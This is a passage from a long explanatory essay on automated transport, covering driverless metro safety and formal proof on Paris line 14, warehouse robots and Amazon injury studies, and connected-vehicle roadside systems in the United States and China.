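The braking rule covers only obstacles that the system knows about. Trains can report their positions, but the railway has to keep out or detect other objects, such as a fallen suitcase. A fixed path also makes this easier, because engineers know in advance exactly what space a train will occupy. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W0397 W0398 Collisions at or Near Minnesota Ave Station* (2025) calls this space the dynamic envelope, and attributes three collisions at or near one station to equipment and structures that intruded into it.

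Fences protect the open track, and platform doors protect the stations. Under the British principles, platform doors open together with the train's doors, and the train cannot leave until every door is closed, locked and clear. Before a GoA4 train enters service, it must meet four yes-or-no conditions: the train signals that it is safe to move, no alarm is active, the doors are locked, and no maintenance restriction applies. Only one of the 16 possible combinations lets the train move.

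Where obstacle detection is necessary and practicable, the regulator wants its range to increase with the train's speed. With the figures above, a train at 10 metres per second needs 70 metres of warning, while one at 20 metres per second needs 240 metres.

In 2019, France's technical service for guided transport recorded people getting onto the tracks 5,431 times where there were no platform doors and 24 times where there were (STRMTG, 2020). The figures for 2020 were 4,340 and 24 (STRMTG, 2021). These counts cover metros and part of the Paris region's RER rail network. They aren't adjusted for traffic, but differences in traffic could hardly explain a ratio of about 200 to one.

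Platform doors can themselves be a hazard, because a person may get caught between the door and the train. In January 2022 a passenger died this way on Shanghai's driverless line 15. The OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes the death to a malfunction or an operational error, but its account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The British principles call for checking the gap between the door and the train before the train leaves.

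### The proof behind Paris line 14

RATP, the Paris transport operator, turned to formal proof after problems with an earlier train-control system called SACEM. Engineers had seen unsafe behaviour during on-site tests, and when experts then tried to prove the software correct, they found safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. As Bonvoisin (2017) recounts in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, the operator then funded a software toolkit called Atelier B, which supports a technique known as the B method. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the method for line 14's train-protection software, which stops a train from doing something dangerous, much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

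Engineers using B start with a short, abstract description of what the software does, along with conditions that must always hold. They then add detail in stages until they can translate the description into program code. At each stage the toolkit generates *proof obligations*, mathematical statements that the engineers must prove. Some state that an operation never breaks the conditions, and others that the more detailed version still does what the abstract one specifies. For the braking rule, a condition might be that the stopping distance never exceeds *d*. The engineers would then have to prove that if this is true before the computer lets the train accelerate, it is still true afterwards.

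For line 14, the engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B and produced 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). A 2014 mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives the number of proof obligations as 27,800. The software proved about 92 per cent of them automatically. People had to guide the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months, at about 15 proofs per person per working day. Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000 lines of Ada, but the lower figure is probably more accurate because it appears in several accounts that are more detailed.

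After the proof was complete, engineers found no bugs in the software during functional, integration or on-site testing, or after the line opened. Most of the people who report this made or paid for the toolkit, so they have an interest in its reputation. One RATP manager made a slightly more modest claim in 1998, that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, the toolkit's developer, reported in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the control software was still protecting trains after the line's latest extension.

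The track made such a proof feasible. The software had to handle a known list of trains, each with a position along a line and a speed, as well as doors and points with only a few states. It didn't have to recognise pedestrians or predict what a cyclist would do. The engineers also proved only the properties that mattered for safety.

### Where the assumptions can fail

*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports that engineers proved another railway system correct on the condition of "absence of failure of its components". Engineers can extend a proof from the software to the whole railway, but the proof still needs assumptions. For New York's Flushing line, Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing Vérification formelle système*, assumed the properties of each subsystem and reasoned from them to the safety of the whole system.

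Suppose slippery rails cut the braking rate in the earlier example from 1 to 0.8 metres per second per second. The train would then need 290 metres to stop instead of 240. Software that applied its rule correctly could still let the train run 50 metres too far.

Physical parts fail on driverless lines. *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), the French state's annual safety report, describes a January 2024 incident involving the guidance system on line b in Rennes. Nobody was hurt, but the line stayed closed until June. It had already been shut for about a month after another incident the previous November. In Lyon, a manufacturing defect caused a parking brake to engage wrongly, and a fire started at one of the train's tyres.

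The driverless Green Line in Taichung, Taiwan, relied on the assumption that its track would be clear. On 10 May 2023 a crane boom fell from a building site onto the line near a station, and a train hit it 41 seconds later. One passenger died and 15 were injured. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the metro company's president told the city council its risk assessments had not considered an object "falling from the sky". "In principle, the track area is supposed to be absolutely clear," he said.

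The line had no system to detect large objects on the track, FTV News reported when investigators issued an interim bulletin. The railway also hadn't given the people present the means to help. A security guard on the platform waved at an attendant on the train, who didn't understand the signal. Station staff had only 15 seconds to stop the train, according to a later article in the Taipei Times (2023). The platform had no emergency stop button, and investigators thought one might have prevented the crash, according to FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024).

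Something similar happened in Marseille in March 2024, on a line with drivers. A driver reported mud coming through the tunnel roof. A few minutes later, another employee reported that a drill from a tramway building site had broken through and come to rest between the rails. The operator stopped the trains, and Fasquel mentions no injuries. The driver's listed duties probably didn't include watching for mud. A driverless railway can replace that kind of attention with sensors, alarms and rules for nearby building sites, but only if its designers anticipate the danger.

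### The safety record

French metros and the RER lines that the state service monitors recorded four accidental deaths and 578 injuries in 2024. These figures cover lines with and without drivers, and exclude suicides, homicides and sudden illness. Fasquel's injury rate implies about 2.6 billion passenger trips, or roughly one death for every 650 million. All four deaths happened at the platform. Two people fell onto the track, one fell between a train and the platform, and a moving train struck the fourth. More than half of the incidents that year were passengers falling over, mostly inside trains.

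Trains collided with each other six times between 2015 and 2024, and none of the collisions injured anyone. That reflects well on railway signalling in general, but it doesn't show how much safer a train is without a driver. Fasquel credits platform doors with helping to reduce falls between trains and platforms, and expects further improvement as more automatic lines with doors enter service. A line with drivers could have platform doors too, so some of the benefit comes from changing the surroundings rather than from automation.

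Metros are also safe because a train can usually stop when something is wrong, but stopping can strand passengers. In February 2024, a train in Toulouse missed a station and a passenger pulled an evacuation handle. More than 1,000 people had to leave eight trains between stations. That December, a computer failure in Lille led to the evacuation of eight more trains.

### Growth, and the price of a fixed track

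Driverless metro lines grew from 205 kilometres in 2000 to 2,279 kilometres at the end of 2023, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by the international public transport association UITP. By then they ran in 60 cities and made up 11 per cent of the world's metro length. Growth since then is easiest to see in China. In *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 包 (2026) give a total of 71 fully automated urban rail lines in 25 Chinese cities at the end of June 2026. About 1,925 kilometres of these lines ran at GoA4, not far short of UITP's worldwide figure for the end of 2023.

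A city that wants this kind of automation has to pay for a railway first, and new lines are expensive. Sydney opened the final stage of a driverless metro project in October 2026, after nine years of construction. It cost 23 billion Australian dollars, twice the first estimate, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026). Much of that money would also have been needed for a metro with drivers, which requires tunnels and stations too.

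Cities can convert existing railways, with some difficulty. The operator of Glasgow's nineteenth-century Subway has been adding new signalling, trains, platform barriers and a control centre so that the line can eventually run without staff on board. According to CLEARSY, RATP planned to convert Paris line 1 without closing it, so automatic and manually driven trains had to share the track for a time. Old lines need new working practices as well as new equipment, and the Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* study, which uses Madrid's line 6 as an example, also covers staffing and emergency plans.

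Even a converted line takes passengers only to its own stations. Guided busways avoid this limit because their vehicles can leave the track. In the O-Bahn system, which Thorpe and colleagues described in 1997, a bus has small horizontal rollers near its front wheels. A centring device lines the bus up as it enters the guideway, and the rollers then press against concrete rails on either side to steer it. The driver still controls the speed, and resumes steering when the bus returns to ordinary streets.

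Precise steering let buses in Essen, Germany, pass through the very narrow streets of the old centre. In Adelaide, Australia, it let engineers build a narrow elevated route over a sensitive wetland. Thorpe and colleagues thought the system worked remarkably well but probably wouldn't extend to mass use. It suited routes with one entrance and one exit, and fleets whose owners maintained them well, because a bus that broke down between the rails would block the buses behind it.

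## Warehouse vehicles, from guide wires to free movement

A warehouse owner can give a vehicle a fixed path far more cheaply than a city can, because the vehicle is slow and the path can be a wire. In 1953 Arthur "Mac" Barrett modified a towing tractor to follow an overhead wire. According to SAE International (2023), this was the first automated guided vehicle, or AGV. According to a short history from Texas A&M University, it pulled a trailer in a grocery warehouse. NMB Technologies' *A Look Back*, a supplier's blog post, puts the wire in the floor. But Material Handling & Logistics' *AGVs follow paths undreamed of by inventor* relies on a former employee of Barrett's company, who remembered wires on ceilings first and in floor slots later.

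Around 1960 British Railways began running driverless "Robotugs" at a goods station in Wolverhampton. Commercial Motor's *Electronic Vehicle Control is a Reality* said that controlling vehicles in a depot was simpler than guiding a tractor across a field. In 1973 Volvo put 280 computer-controlled automated guided vehicles (AGVs) into its car plant at Kalmar, Sweden, instead of the usual conveyor.

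### How a vehicle finds its position

Since then, engineers have gradually moved the path out of the floor and into software.

| Method | What the owner installs | How the vehicle finds its position | How the owner changes a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | A cable carrying a signal | Coils sense how far the vehicle is to one side | Cut the floor and lay new cable |
| Tape | A magnetic or coloured strip | A sensor follows the strip | Peel it up and stick it elsewhere |
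| Reflectors | Reflective targets on walls and columns | A rotating laser measures the angles to at least three of them | Edit a stored path |
| Floor codes | A grid of printed squares | A camera reads the location from each square | Choose different squares |
| Mapping | Little or nothing | A laser scanner compares the building with a stored map | Leave it to the robot |

Between reference points, a vehicle can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels. If the count is wrong by 1 per cent, a vehicle that reads a code every metre is never more than about a centimetre out, but it would drift by a metre over 100 metres of blank floor.

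An autonomous mobile robot, or AMR, uses the last method in the table. Someone first drives it around the building while it records the distances to walls, columns and racks. Software fits the overlapping scans together into a map. To locate itself later, the robot compares its latest scan with the map, trying slightly different positions and headings and keeping the combination that fits best. This works badly where places look alike or have changed. A long bare corridor gives almost the same scan all the way along, and a map made while pallets lined a wall is wrong once someone moves them.

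The difference matters most when a pallet blocks the way. A basic AGV has only one path, so it stops and waits, as do any vehicles behind it. An AMR marks the pallet as an obstacle and looks for another route, around it or along a different aisle. The AMR keeps working, but its movements are harder for people nearby to predict. People use the two labels loosely. SAE International counts vehicles guided by cameras and lasers as AGVs, and says people may call the newer ones AMRs.

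### Amazon's closed floor

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. Kiva's *drive units* are squat machines that slide under a set of shelves, called a pod, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the floor. The worker takes out the item a customer ordered, and the drive unit carries the pod away. A camera underneath the unit reads codes on the floor, and another camera facing up identifies the pod. Fences keep people out of the area where the units run.

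Central software plans the traffic. In a simple version, it reserves each grid square for one robot at a time, and a robot may enter only the squares reserved for it. The robots therefore don't have to recognise each other or predict what the others will do. The stopping rule for metro trains applies here too. A drive unit that travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and brakes at 1 metre per second per second needs about 1.4 metres to stop. If the squares are a metre wide, it must always have at least two squares reserved ahead of it.

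People still have to go in sometimes, for instance when an item falls off a pod. Amazon's staff used to mark off the squares where they would be working. Later the company made the workers, like the floor, easier for the robots to sense by giving them vests with transmitters. The robots could then detect a wearer from further away and change their routes.

Amazon has since improved the planning while leaving the floor much as it was. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements. Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, compared it to a traffic management system for a city full of cars (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The Robot Report wrote at the time that Amazon expected DeepFleet to cut the fleet's travel times by 10 per cent. If conventional software still enforces the reservations, a bad suggestion from a model like this wastes time but can't cause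 a collision.

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in the middle of 2025, at a site in Japan, when it had about 1.56 million employees. Chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders again put the total at more than a million (The Robot Report, 2026). BTW Media puts the number of sites at more than 300, an average of roughly 3,300 robots each. Many of the robots are still drive units. The current models are Hercules and Titan, and Titan can lift twice as much as Hercules (News_Amazon, *One million robots now operating in fulfillment centers*). Hercules units were carrying goods at a warehouse in Kent, Washington, when Stroh toured it in August (2026, *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*).

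### Robots among people

Proteus, which The Robot Report calls Amazon's first true autonomous mobile robot, works outside the fences. It carries a small lidar, a laser scanner that measures nearby objects and people in three dimensions. According to WIRED, it has a face made of coloured lights, with eyes that can turn into hearts. A face can help people guess what a robot will do next, which matters more when the robot doesn't follow a fixed line.

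Amazon has given Proteus more freedom in stages. In June 2026 it was working only in the dock areas of 25 American sites, moving carts that weighed up to nearly 400 kilograms. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that the next version will be able to travel across warehouse floors and take instructions in ordinary language. Amazon plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. "You tell it what needs to be done," Dresser said, and the robot works out the priority, route and timing.

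### Fences, scanners and speed limits

The safety case for a closed floor depends mostly on nobody being inside while the robots are moving freely. Engineers can check this with fences and gate switches, without knowing the robots' routes. Once people and robots share a floor, the case depends on each robot detecting a person and stopping in time.

ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers both arrangements. In a "confined zone", barriers and interlocked gates keep people out, and opening a gate must stop the trucks. Elsewhere, a truck must detect people in its path across the full width of the truck and its load. Testers check this with a cylinder 200 millimetres thick lying on the floor, which represents a body, and an upright one 70 millimetres thick, which represents a leg. The standard also requires half a metre of clearance on each side of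 the route so that a truck can't crush someone against a wall. Where there is less room, the truck normally has to slow to 0.3 metres per second.

Slowing down shortens a robot's stopping distance and reduces its kinetic energy. A robot that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 1 metre per second per second needs nearly 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only about 14 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. The same reduction in speed cuts the kinetic energy of a 400-kilogram load from 450 joules to 18.

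The clearance rule limits an AMR's ability to go around obstacles. If an aisle is 3 metres wide and a pallet takes up 1.2 metres of it, a robot 80 centimetres wide with half a metre of clearance on each side needs exactly the 1.8 metres that are left. In a slightly narrower aisle, it has to creep past, find another route or wait like an AGV.

The scanner that stops the robot can be much simpler than the software that plans its route. It only has to detect whether something is inside a set area ahead, not identify it as a person or a box. This makes it the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It can stop the robot for anything it detects, because an unnecessary stop in a warehouse wastes only a few seconds.

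The standard requires the detection system to meet performance level d, a reliability grade that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A million hours is 114 years for one robot, but if a million robots ran continuously at that limit, one detection system would fail every hour on average. Few of those failures would hurt anyone, because a person would also have to be in the way. The failure rate is still a good reason to keep people out of places where thousands of robots run.

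The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those with an arm on top. Its first part sets requirements for the manufacturer, and its second requires the installer to assess the risks of the particular site. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robot arms, requires the installer to keep people away from the arm or control the danger in another way, such as slowing the arm as someone approaches or limiting the force of a collision.

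### What happened to the workers

Although Amazon's warehouse floor is orderly, each pod holds a jumble of products that are hard for a machine to handle, so people still do much of the picking. Amazon has begun to automate this too. Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, works on the highest and lowest rows, where people have to stretch or bend. Those who still pick by hand no longer have to walk to the shelves, because the drive units bring the pods to them, and the next pod can arrive as soon as they finish with the last.

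Early comparisons suggested that sites with robots were more dangerous. Engadget reported that the news organisation Reveal had found a 50 per cent higher rate of serious injuries at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without between 2016 and 2019. According to OnLabor, a coalition of unions found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at other sites.

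*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) reports a more mixed result, associating robots with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. Its data covered more than 140 American Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The library record for an earlier version (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) lists the method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". The simpler form compares how much an outcome changed in one group with how much it changed in another, which cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as the kind of building. A third comparison helps to remove trends that affected one group more than the other. This is better evidence than a plain comparison of injury rates, though it is not an experiment.

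The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies probably define a serious injury differently. Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe if it makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties. But Sanders, the senator who later investigated Amazon, counted an injury as serious in a letter if the worker either missed work or switched to modified duty. If Reveal and the unions used that definition, their totals include many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

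If a conventional warehouse had 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, applying the two percentages would give 60 severe and 177 non-severe, so the total would rise by about 18 per cent even though severe injuries fell. To match the unions' 54 per cent, the conventional warehouse would need about 20 severe injuries for every 80 non-severe ones. Definitions may therefore explain the direction of the unions' result, but other differences between the sites could account for part of its size.

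Burtch and colleagues attribute at least some of the extra non-severe injuries to the faster pace. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two or three times as high as at other warehouses. The repetition burned some of them out and made others "zone out".

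Amazon had studied how pace affects injuries. One internal project set an upper limit on picking to prevent back injuries. Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations* gives the limit as 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour if workers pick for nine of the ten hours. Staff for the Democratic-led majority on a Senate labour committee interviewed pickers at robotic sites. Three said Amazon expected 350 items an hour, 62 per cent above the limit, and a fourth said 450. These are only four people, but the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) also cites an internal Amazon document from 2020 with a rate of 282, about 31 per cent above the limit. Amazon never enforced the limit. It told the committee that the software it had tried, which prompted workers to take short breaks, could not enforce it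 for technical reasons. The committee replied that Amazon could have lowered the rates instead.

Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed". It argued that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, but they had fallen. According to company figures in EHS Today's *Is Amazon Hiding Its Injury Rate?*, Amazon's American rate of recordable injuries fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that caused lost working time fell by 75 per cent. Amazon says deliveries got faster because it keeps goods closer to customers, not because it pushes people harder.

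A parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster, so delivery times don't show whether fast picking causes injuries. The company's totals also combine robotic sites with others. If lost-time injuries fell by 75 per cent while the total fell by only 28, milder injuries must have fallen by less than 28 per cent, and may have risen. Burtch and colleagues found a similar shift away from severe injuries.

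The robots probably reduce broken bones among workers but increase wrist and back injuries. Floridi's worry about people adjusting to machines fits this case well, because the floor suits the drive units and the pickers have to keep up. But Amazon could keep the robots and ask for fewer picks, so the pace is a management decision rather than a technical requirement.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the most ambitious attempt to put general agents to work. Their makers leave the building as it is, including the stairs and door handles, and try to build a machine with the right limbs for it. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, is sceptical. "From function, we derive form," he told AFP in a November 2025 interview carried by Space Daily, and he said that starting with the form gets this backwards. Amazon has a million robots of other shapes, so Brady is not a neutral judge, but early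 deployments give his view some support.

In November 2025 Figure, an American company, reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots repeatedly took parts from a rack and placed them in a welding fixture. The same month another maker, Agility Robotics, said that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia, where they worked in an area separated from people. Both companies had built their robots for human surroundings, but these workplaces were rather orderly.

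This is partly because humanoids have to keep their balance. An emergency stop that cuts power usually makes a wheeled robot safe, but it could make a humanoid fall on someone. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance.

### Changing one warehouse at a time

Amazon owns both its warehouses and its robots, so it can make the floor easier for robots to read and also make the robots more capable. It can convert its warehouses gradually. Its twelfth generation of warehouse opened in Louisiana with eight robot systems while the eleventh was still in use in Tennessee (Fortune, 2024). Amazon can also drop an idea quickly. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a system of coordinated robot arms in October 2025. By the following February, Amazon had stopped using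 the system in its operations, though it kept the underlying technology. The planners of the automated highway, by contrast, were supposed to settle on a single design.

A stable floor also lets an owner replace robots without rebuilding the warehouse around them. In *Bellum Longum et Desertum*, Tina (2026), a product manager at Amazon Robotics, describes specifying Titan so that it could replace either of two older heavy drive units and also carry new kinds of storage. One of those older models, the R-CE, dated from Kiva's 2007 range. After some alarming but ultimately harmless incidents, Amazon recalled R-CE units from across the country for an emergency refit in its busiest season, which it could do without asking anyone else because it was the sole owner. It later had to correct the refit.

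It could also put off replacing them. Engineers had designed the R-CE to last ten years, and Amazon stopped making it in 2015, but the division that handled bulky goods kept using it because it still worked reliably. Tina's managers agreed that it had to be replaced, but for a long time nobody would take on the work because keeping things running produced no measurable savings.

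## Roadside equipment for connected cars in the United States and China

No single company like Amazon controls both public roads and the cars on them. Companies build the cars, drivers buy them, and governments run the traffic lights. *V2X*, short for "vehicle-to-everything", aims to give cars more information about these roads while leaving the lanes open to everyone. Cars exchange short radio messages with each other and with *roadside units*, which road authorities mount on poles or traffic lights, often next to cameras and radar.

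Nearby devices can transmit directly to each other. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) recommends this method for safety warnings because it has little delay. Information about conditions farther away can go over the ordinary mobile network.

| Message | What it contains | What a car could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | The colour of each light and the time until it changes | Adjust its speed to arrive on green, or check a light that its camera can't see well |
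| Hazard | The location of roadworks, ice or a stopped vehicle | Slow down or change lanes before its own sensors detect anything |
| Vehicle status | The sender's position and speed | Brake for a car coming round a blind corner |
| Detected objects | The positions of people and vehicles that a roadside camera or another car has picked up | Brake for someone who is out of sight and has no radio |

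Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 18 seconds. At that speed it would arrive after about 14 seconds and have to stop. If it slows to 40 km/h, it will arrive just as the light changes.

### A pedestrian behind a parked lorry

The most valuable messages concern things that no sensor on the car could detect. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is about to pass a lorry 2.5 metres wide standing at the kerb, leaving a gap of one metre. A pedestrian steps off the kerb just in front of the lorry and crosses at 1.4 metres per second, taking 1.8 seconds to clear the lorry and another 0.7 seconds to reach the car's path.

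When a pedestrian starts to cross from behind a lorry, a camera on a pole across the street can see their first step while an approaching car is about 35 metres from the point where their paths cross. The car's own camera can't see the pedestrian until they come out from behind the lorry, when the car is only 10 metres from that point.

If the roadside camera, its computer and the radio together take 0.3 seconds, the warning arrives when the car is about 31 metres from the pedestrian. A car that responds in another 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second per second needs 18 metres, so it stops easily. With only its own camera, the same car would still be doing about 38 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. A human driver who received the roadside warning and took one second to react would need 28 metres and would just stop in time.

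Another car can also supply the warning. The parts maker Valeo and its partner Marben demonstrated this on the road with two cars that shared sensor data about a pedestrian at an obstructed intersection, according to *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation* by 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the technology.

### American radio policy since 1999

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 MHz of radio spectrum near 5.9 GHz for transport and chose a technology called DSRC for it. The FCC's *Modernizing the 5.9 GHz Band* (2020) reported that almost nobody had deployed DSRC and that the spectrum was largely unused.

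The Department of Transportation proposed a rule that could have changed that by requiring DSRC radios in all new cars and other light vehicles. In 2017 its road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that using the radios to warn drivers about cross traffic at intersections and oncoming cars during left turns would, once fully implemented, prevent at least 439,000 crashes and save between 987 and 1,366 lives a year. The department never adopted the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2023.

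The FCC had already opened the lower 45 megahertz of the spectrum to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi in 2020, keeping the upper 30 for vehicles. One reason, according to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), was that the services planned for DSRC "had not come to fruition" in 20 years. The FCC also told the remaining users to switch to C-V2X, a newer technology that is based on mobile-phone standards and cannot communicate with DSRC. According to the FCC (2025), the two-year transition began on 13 December 2024, so road authorities have until mid-December 2026 to stop using their DSRC units.

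The department's 2024 plan set targets for C-V2X and similar systems. By 2028, V2X was to be on 20 per cent of the National Highway System and at a quarter of the intersections with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas, and two carmakers were to be building compatible cars or to have committed to doing so. By 2036, V2X was to be at three-quarters of all American intersections. The targets are not binding, and the plan came with no dedicated funding. The department counted about $200 million in active grant projects. Verizon's sales document *V2X The Opportunity Is Now* puts the number of American intersections with traffic lights at 330,000, so the grants would come to about $600 per intersection.

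American deployment still looks local in 2026. Atlanta became the country's first "Day One Deployment District" for C-V2X in September 2025, and 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes American progress by pointing to that district and to demonstrations. In *V2X & Connected Transportation*, the trade body ITS America lists regulatory barriers, interoperability and deployment at scale among its priorities for 2026.

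### Why the first radios do so little

A car's radio benefits its driver only when another radio is nearby. If 10 per cent of cars carry radios and cars meet at random, the chance that both cars have one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance is about 6 per cent at 25 per cent adoption and reaches 50 per cent only at about 71 per cent adoption. If the benefits of NHTSA's two warnings were proportional to this chance, putting radios in a tenth of American cars would save only 10 to 14 lives a year.

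Even if the law required a radio in every new car, it would take more than ten years for half of all encounters to involve two equipped cars, assuming owners replaced one car in fifteen each year. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* forecast that, without a requirement, only 16 per cent of the vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X. It would take years longer for 16 per cent of all cars on the road to have it, and even then fewer than 3 per cent of encounters would be between two equipped cars.

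Roadside units make a connection more likely because only one car at the intersection needs a radio. A unit's camera can also detect people and cars without radios. But if a quarter of intersections had units and a tenth of cars had radios, both spread at random, a car would be able to use a unit in only 2.5 per cent of all passes through intersections. Cities can do better by equipping their own buses and the intersections along their routes, because those buses regularly pass those intersections. The American plan therefore asked ten public fleets to fit radios by 2028.

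### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China's government has tried to break the deadlock by building the roadside equipment first. Its "vehicle-road-cloud integration" programme connects cars to roadside sensors and to cloud platforms that combine data from many intersections. In July 2024 the industry ministry named 20 pilot cities, including Beijing and Shanghai. According to Yicai's *China Rolls Out Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Trials Across 20 Cities*, the ministry wanted the cities to find a way for state-owned platforms, carmakers, network operators and technology companies to share the proceeds.

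Caixin Global's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Paves the Way for Intelligent Driving* reported that proposed investments in China's vehicle-road-cloud projects might exceed 600 billion yuan by the end of 2024. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* estimated that the whole programme would cost about 2.7 trillion yuan, or 500,000 yuan for each of China's 5.4 million kilometres of road. That figure may be too low, since "intelligent highways" have cost an average of 4.8 million yuan per kilometre, according to CAREC's *PRC Intelligent Transportation System*.

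City intersections are expensive too. A company employee quoted in Caixin's *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China’s Road Connectivity Plan* said that equipping one could cost as much as 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, including cameras, radar and computers. 东方财富网's *北京投46亿布局16区域 “车路云一体化”迎“全链路”利好* (2026) lists a Beijing project with a similar cost per intersection, at 835 million yuan for 1,512 intersections in five districts, or about 552,000 yuan each. It was one of eight planned tenders that the city published within three weeks, worth 4.59 billion yuan in total, a level of spending that most Chinese cities can't afford.

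拾元 (2025), in *2025车路云一体化年终总结*, interviewed ten people involved in the pilots, mostly managers at the companies and centres that run them. Yang Lei, whose company works on the project in Wuxi, said the city had covered 5,000 kilometres of road and connected more than 4,000 sets of traffic lights. Yang also said that peak capacity had risen by 17 per cent and that congestion on main routes lasted 12 minutes less. Much of that gain may have come from coordinating the lights, which works even if no car has a radio.

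Beijing tested the cars more directly. Fifteen carmakers took part in trials of cooperative emergency braking and of advice on what speed to drive to reach a green light. With the speed advice, test cars got through lights without stopping about 50 per cent more often. The manager in charge reported a 100 per cent success rate for the braking tests, but this is weak evidence without the number of tests.

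Some cities had paused their projects. In interviews, Liu Jinjing, a director of the company behind a pilot in Shenzhen, described places that had built blindly and left equipment idle, and Yao Danya, a professor of automation at Tsinghua University, said roadside data was not yet accurate or stable enough to control a car directly. One Chinese standard requires positions to be accurate to half a metre and systems to detect at least 99 per cent of targets, but weather and poor installation make real performance uneven. In the example of the lorry, the pedestrian's position could be wrong by half a metre, which takes about a third of a second to walk. The car travels five metres in that time.

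Carmakers have been slow to join. Soon after the pilots began, All About Industries' *China* cited a Chinese newspaper that described carmakers as waiting to see what happened. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that about 4 per cent of vehicles had C-V2X in 2025. If that were the share on the road, both cars would be equipped in about one encounter in 625. TechInsights forecasts about 25 per cent by 2030, provided the government tightens its requirements.

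Carmakers have been much quicker to sell features that work without roadside equipment. In July 2026 Xinhua reported industry ministry figures showing that 70.5 per cent of passenger cars that year came with combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. The 20 pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 roadside and other devices, which served just over 100,000 vehicles, or fewer than two per device.

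In October 2026 Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua engineer and a leading advocate of the programme, said 22 carmakers had joined, up from 15, and were testing 21 models. *车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (张, 2026) reports that drivers will first get the functions through apps on the car's screen, and that carmakers plan to connect them to driving systems in 2027. By July 2026 roadside equipment covered about 32,000 kilometres, or 0.6 per cent of China's roads.

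### Should roads adapt to cars?

Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, argued in Wired that self-driving cars needed changes to roads and to people's attitudes. He wanted construction crews to log roadworks in advance, police to have a reliable way of directing cars, and cities to paint clearer lanes and make the state of traffic lights easier to determine. He also wanted tools to help people understand what a car was about to do. These proposals are more modest than the remark about considerate pedestrians that The Verge attributed to him and Brooks doubted.

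Brad Templeton, who was working with the delivery-robot company Starship, responded in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. His "first law of robocars" is that you don't change the infrastructure. He wrote that Google's car had a map of the road's texture, so cracks and worn paint helped it find its position. A good map also lets a car locate every traffic light and the pixels of the camera image to check. The car waits if it can't confirm a green light, and it can call a remote operator if it can't understand a police officer. Templeton did agree with Ng about roadworks, because logging them takes little more than a phone app.

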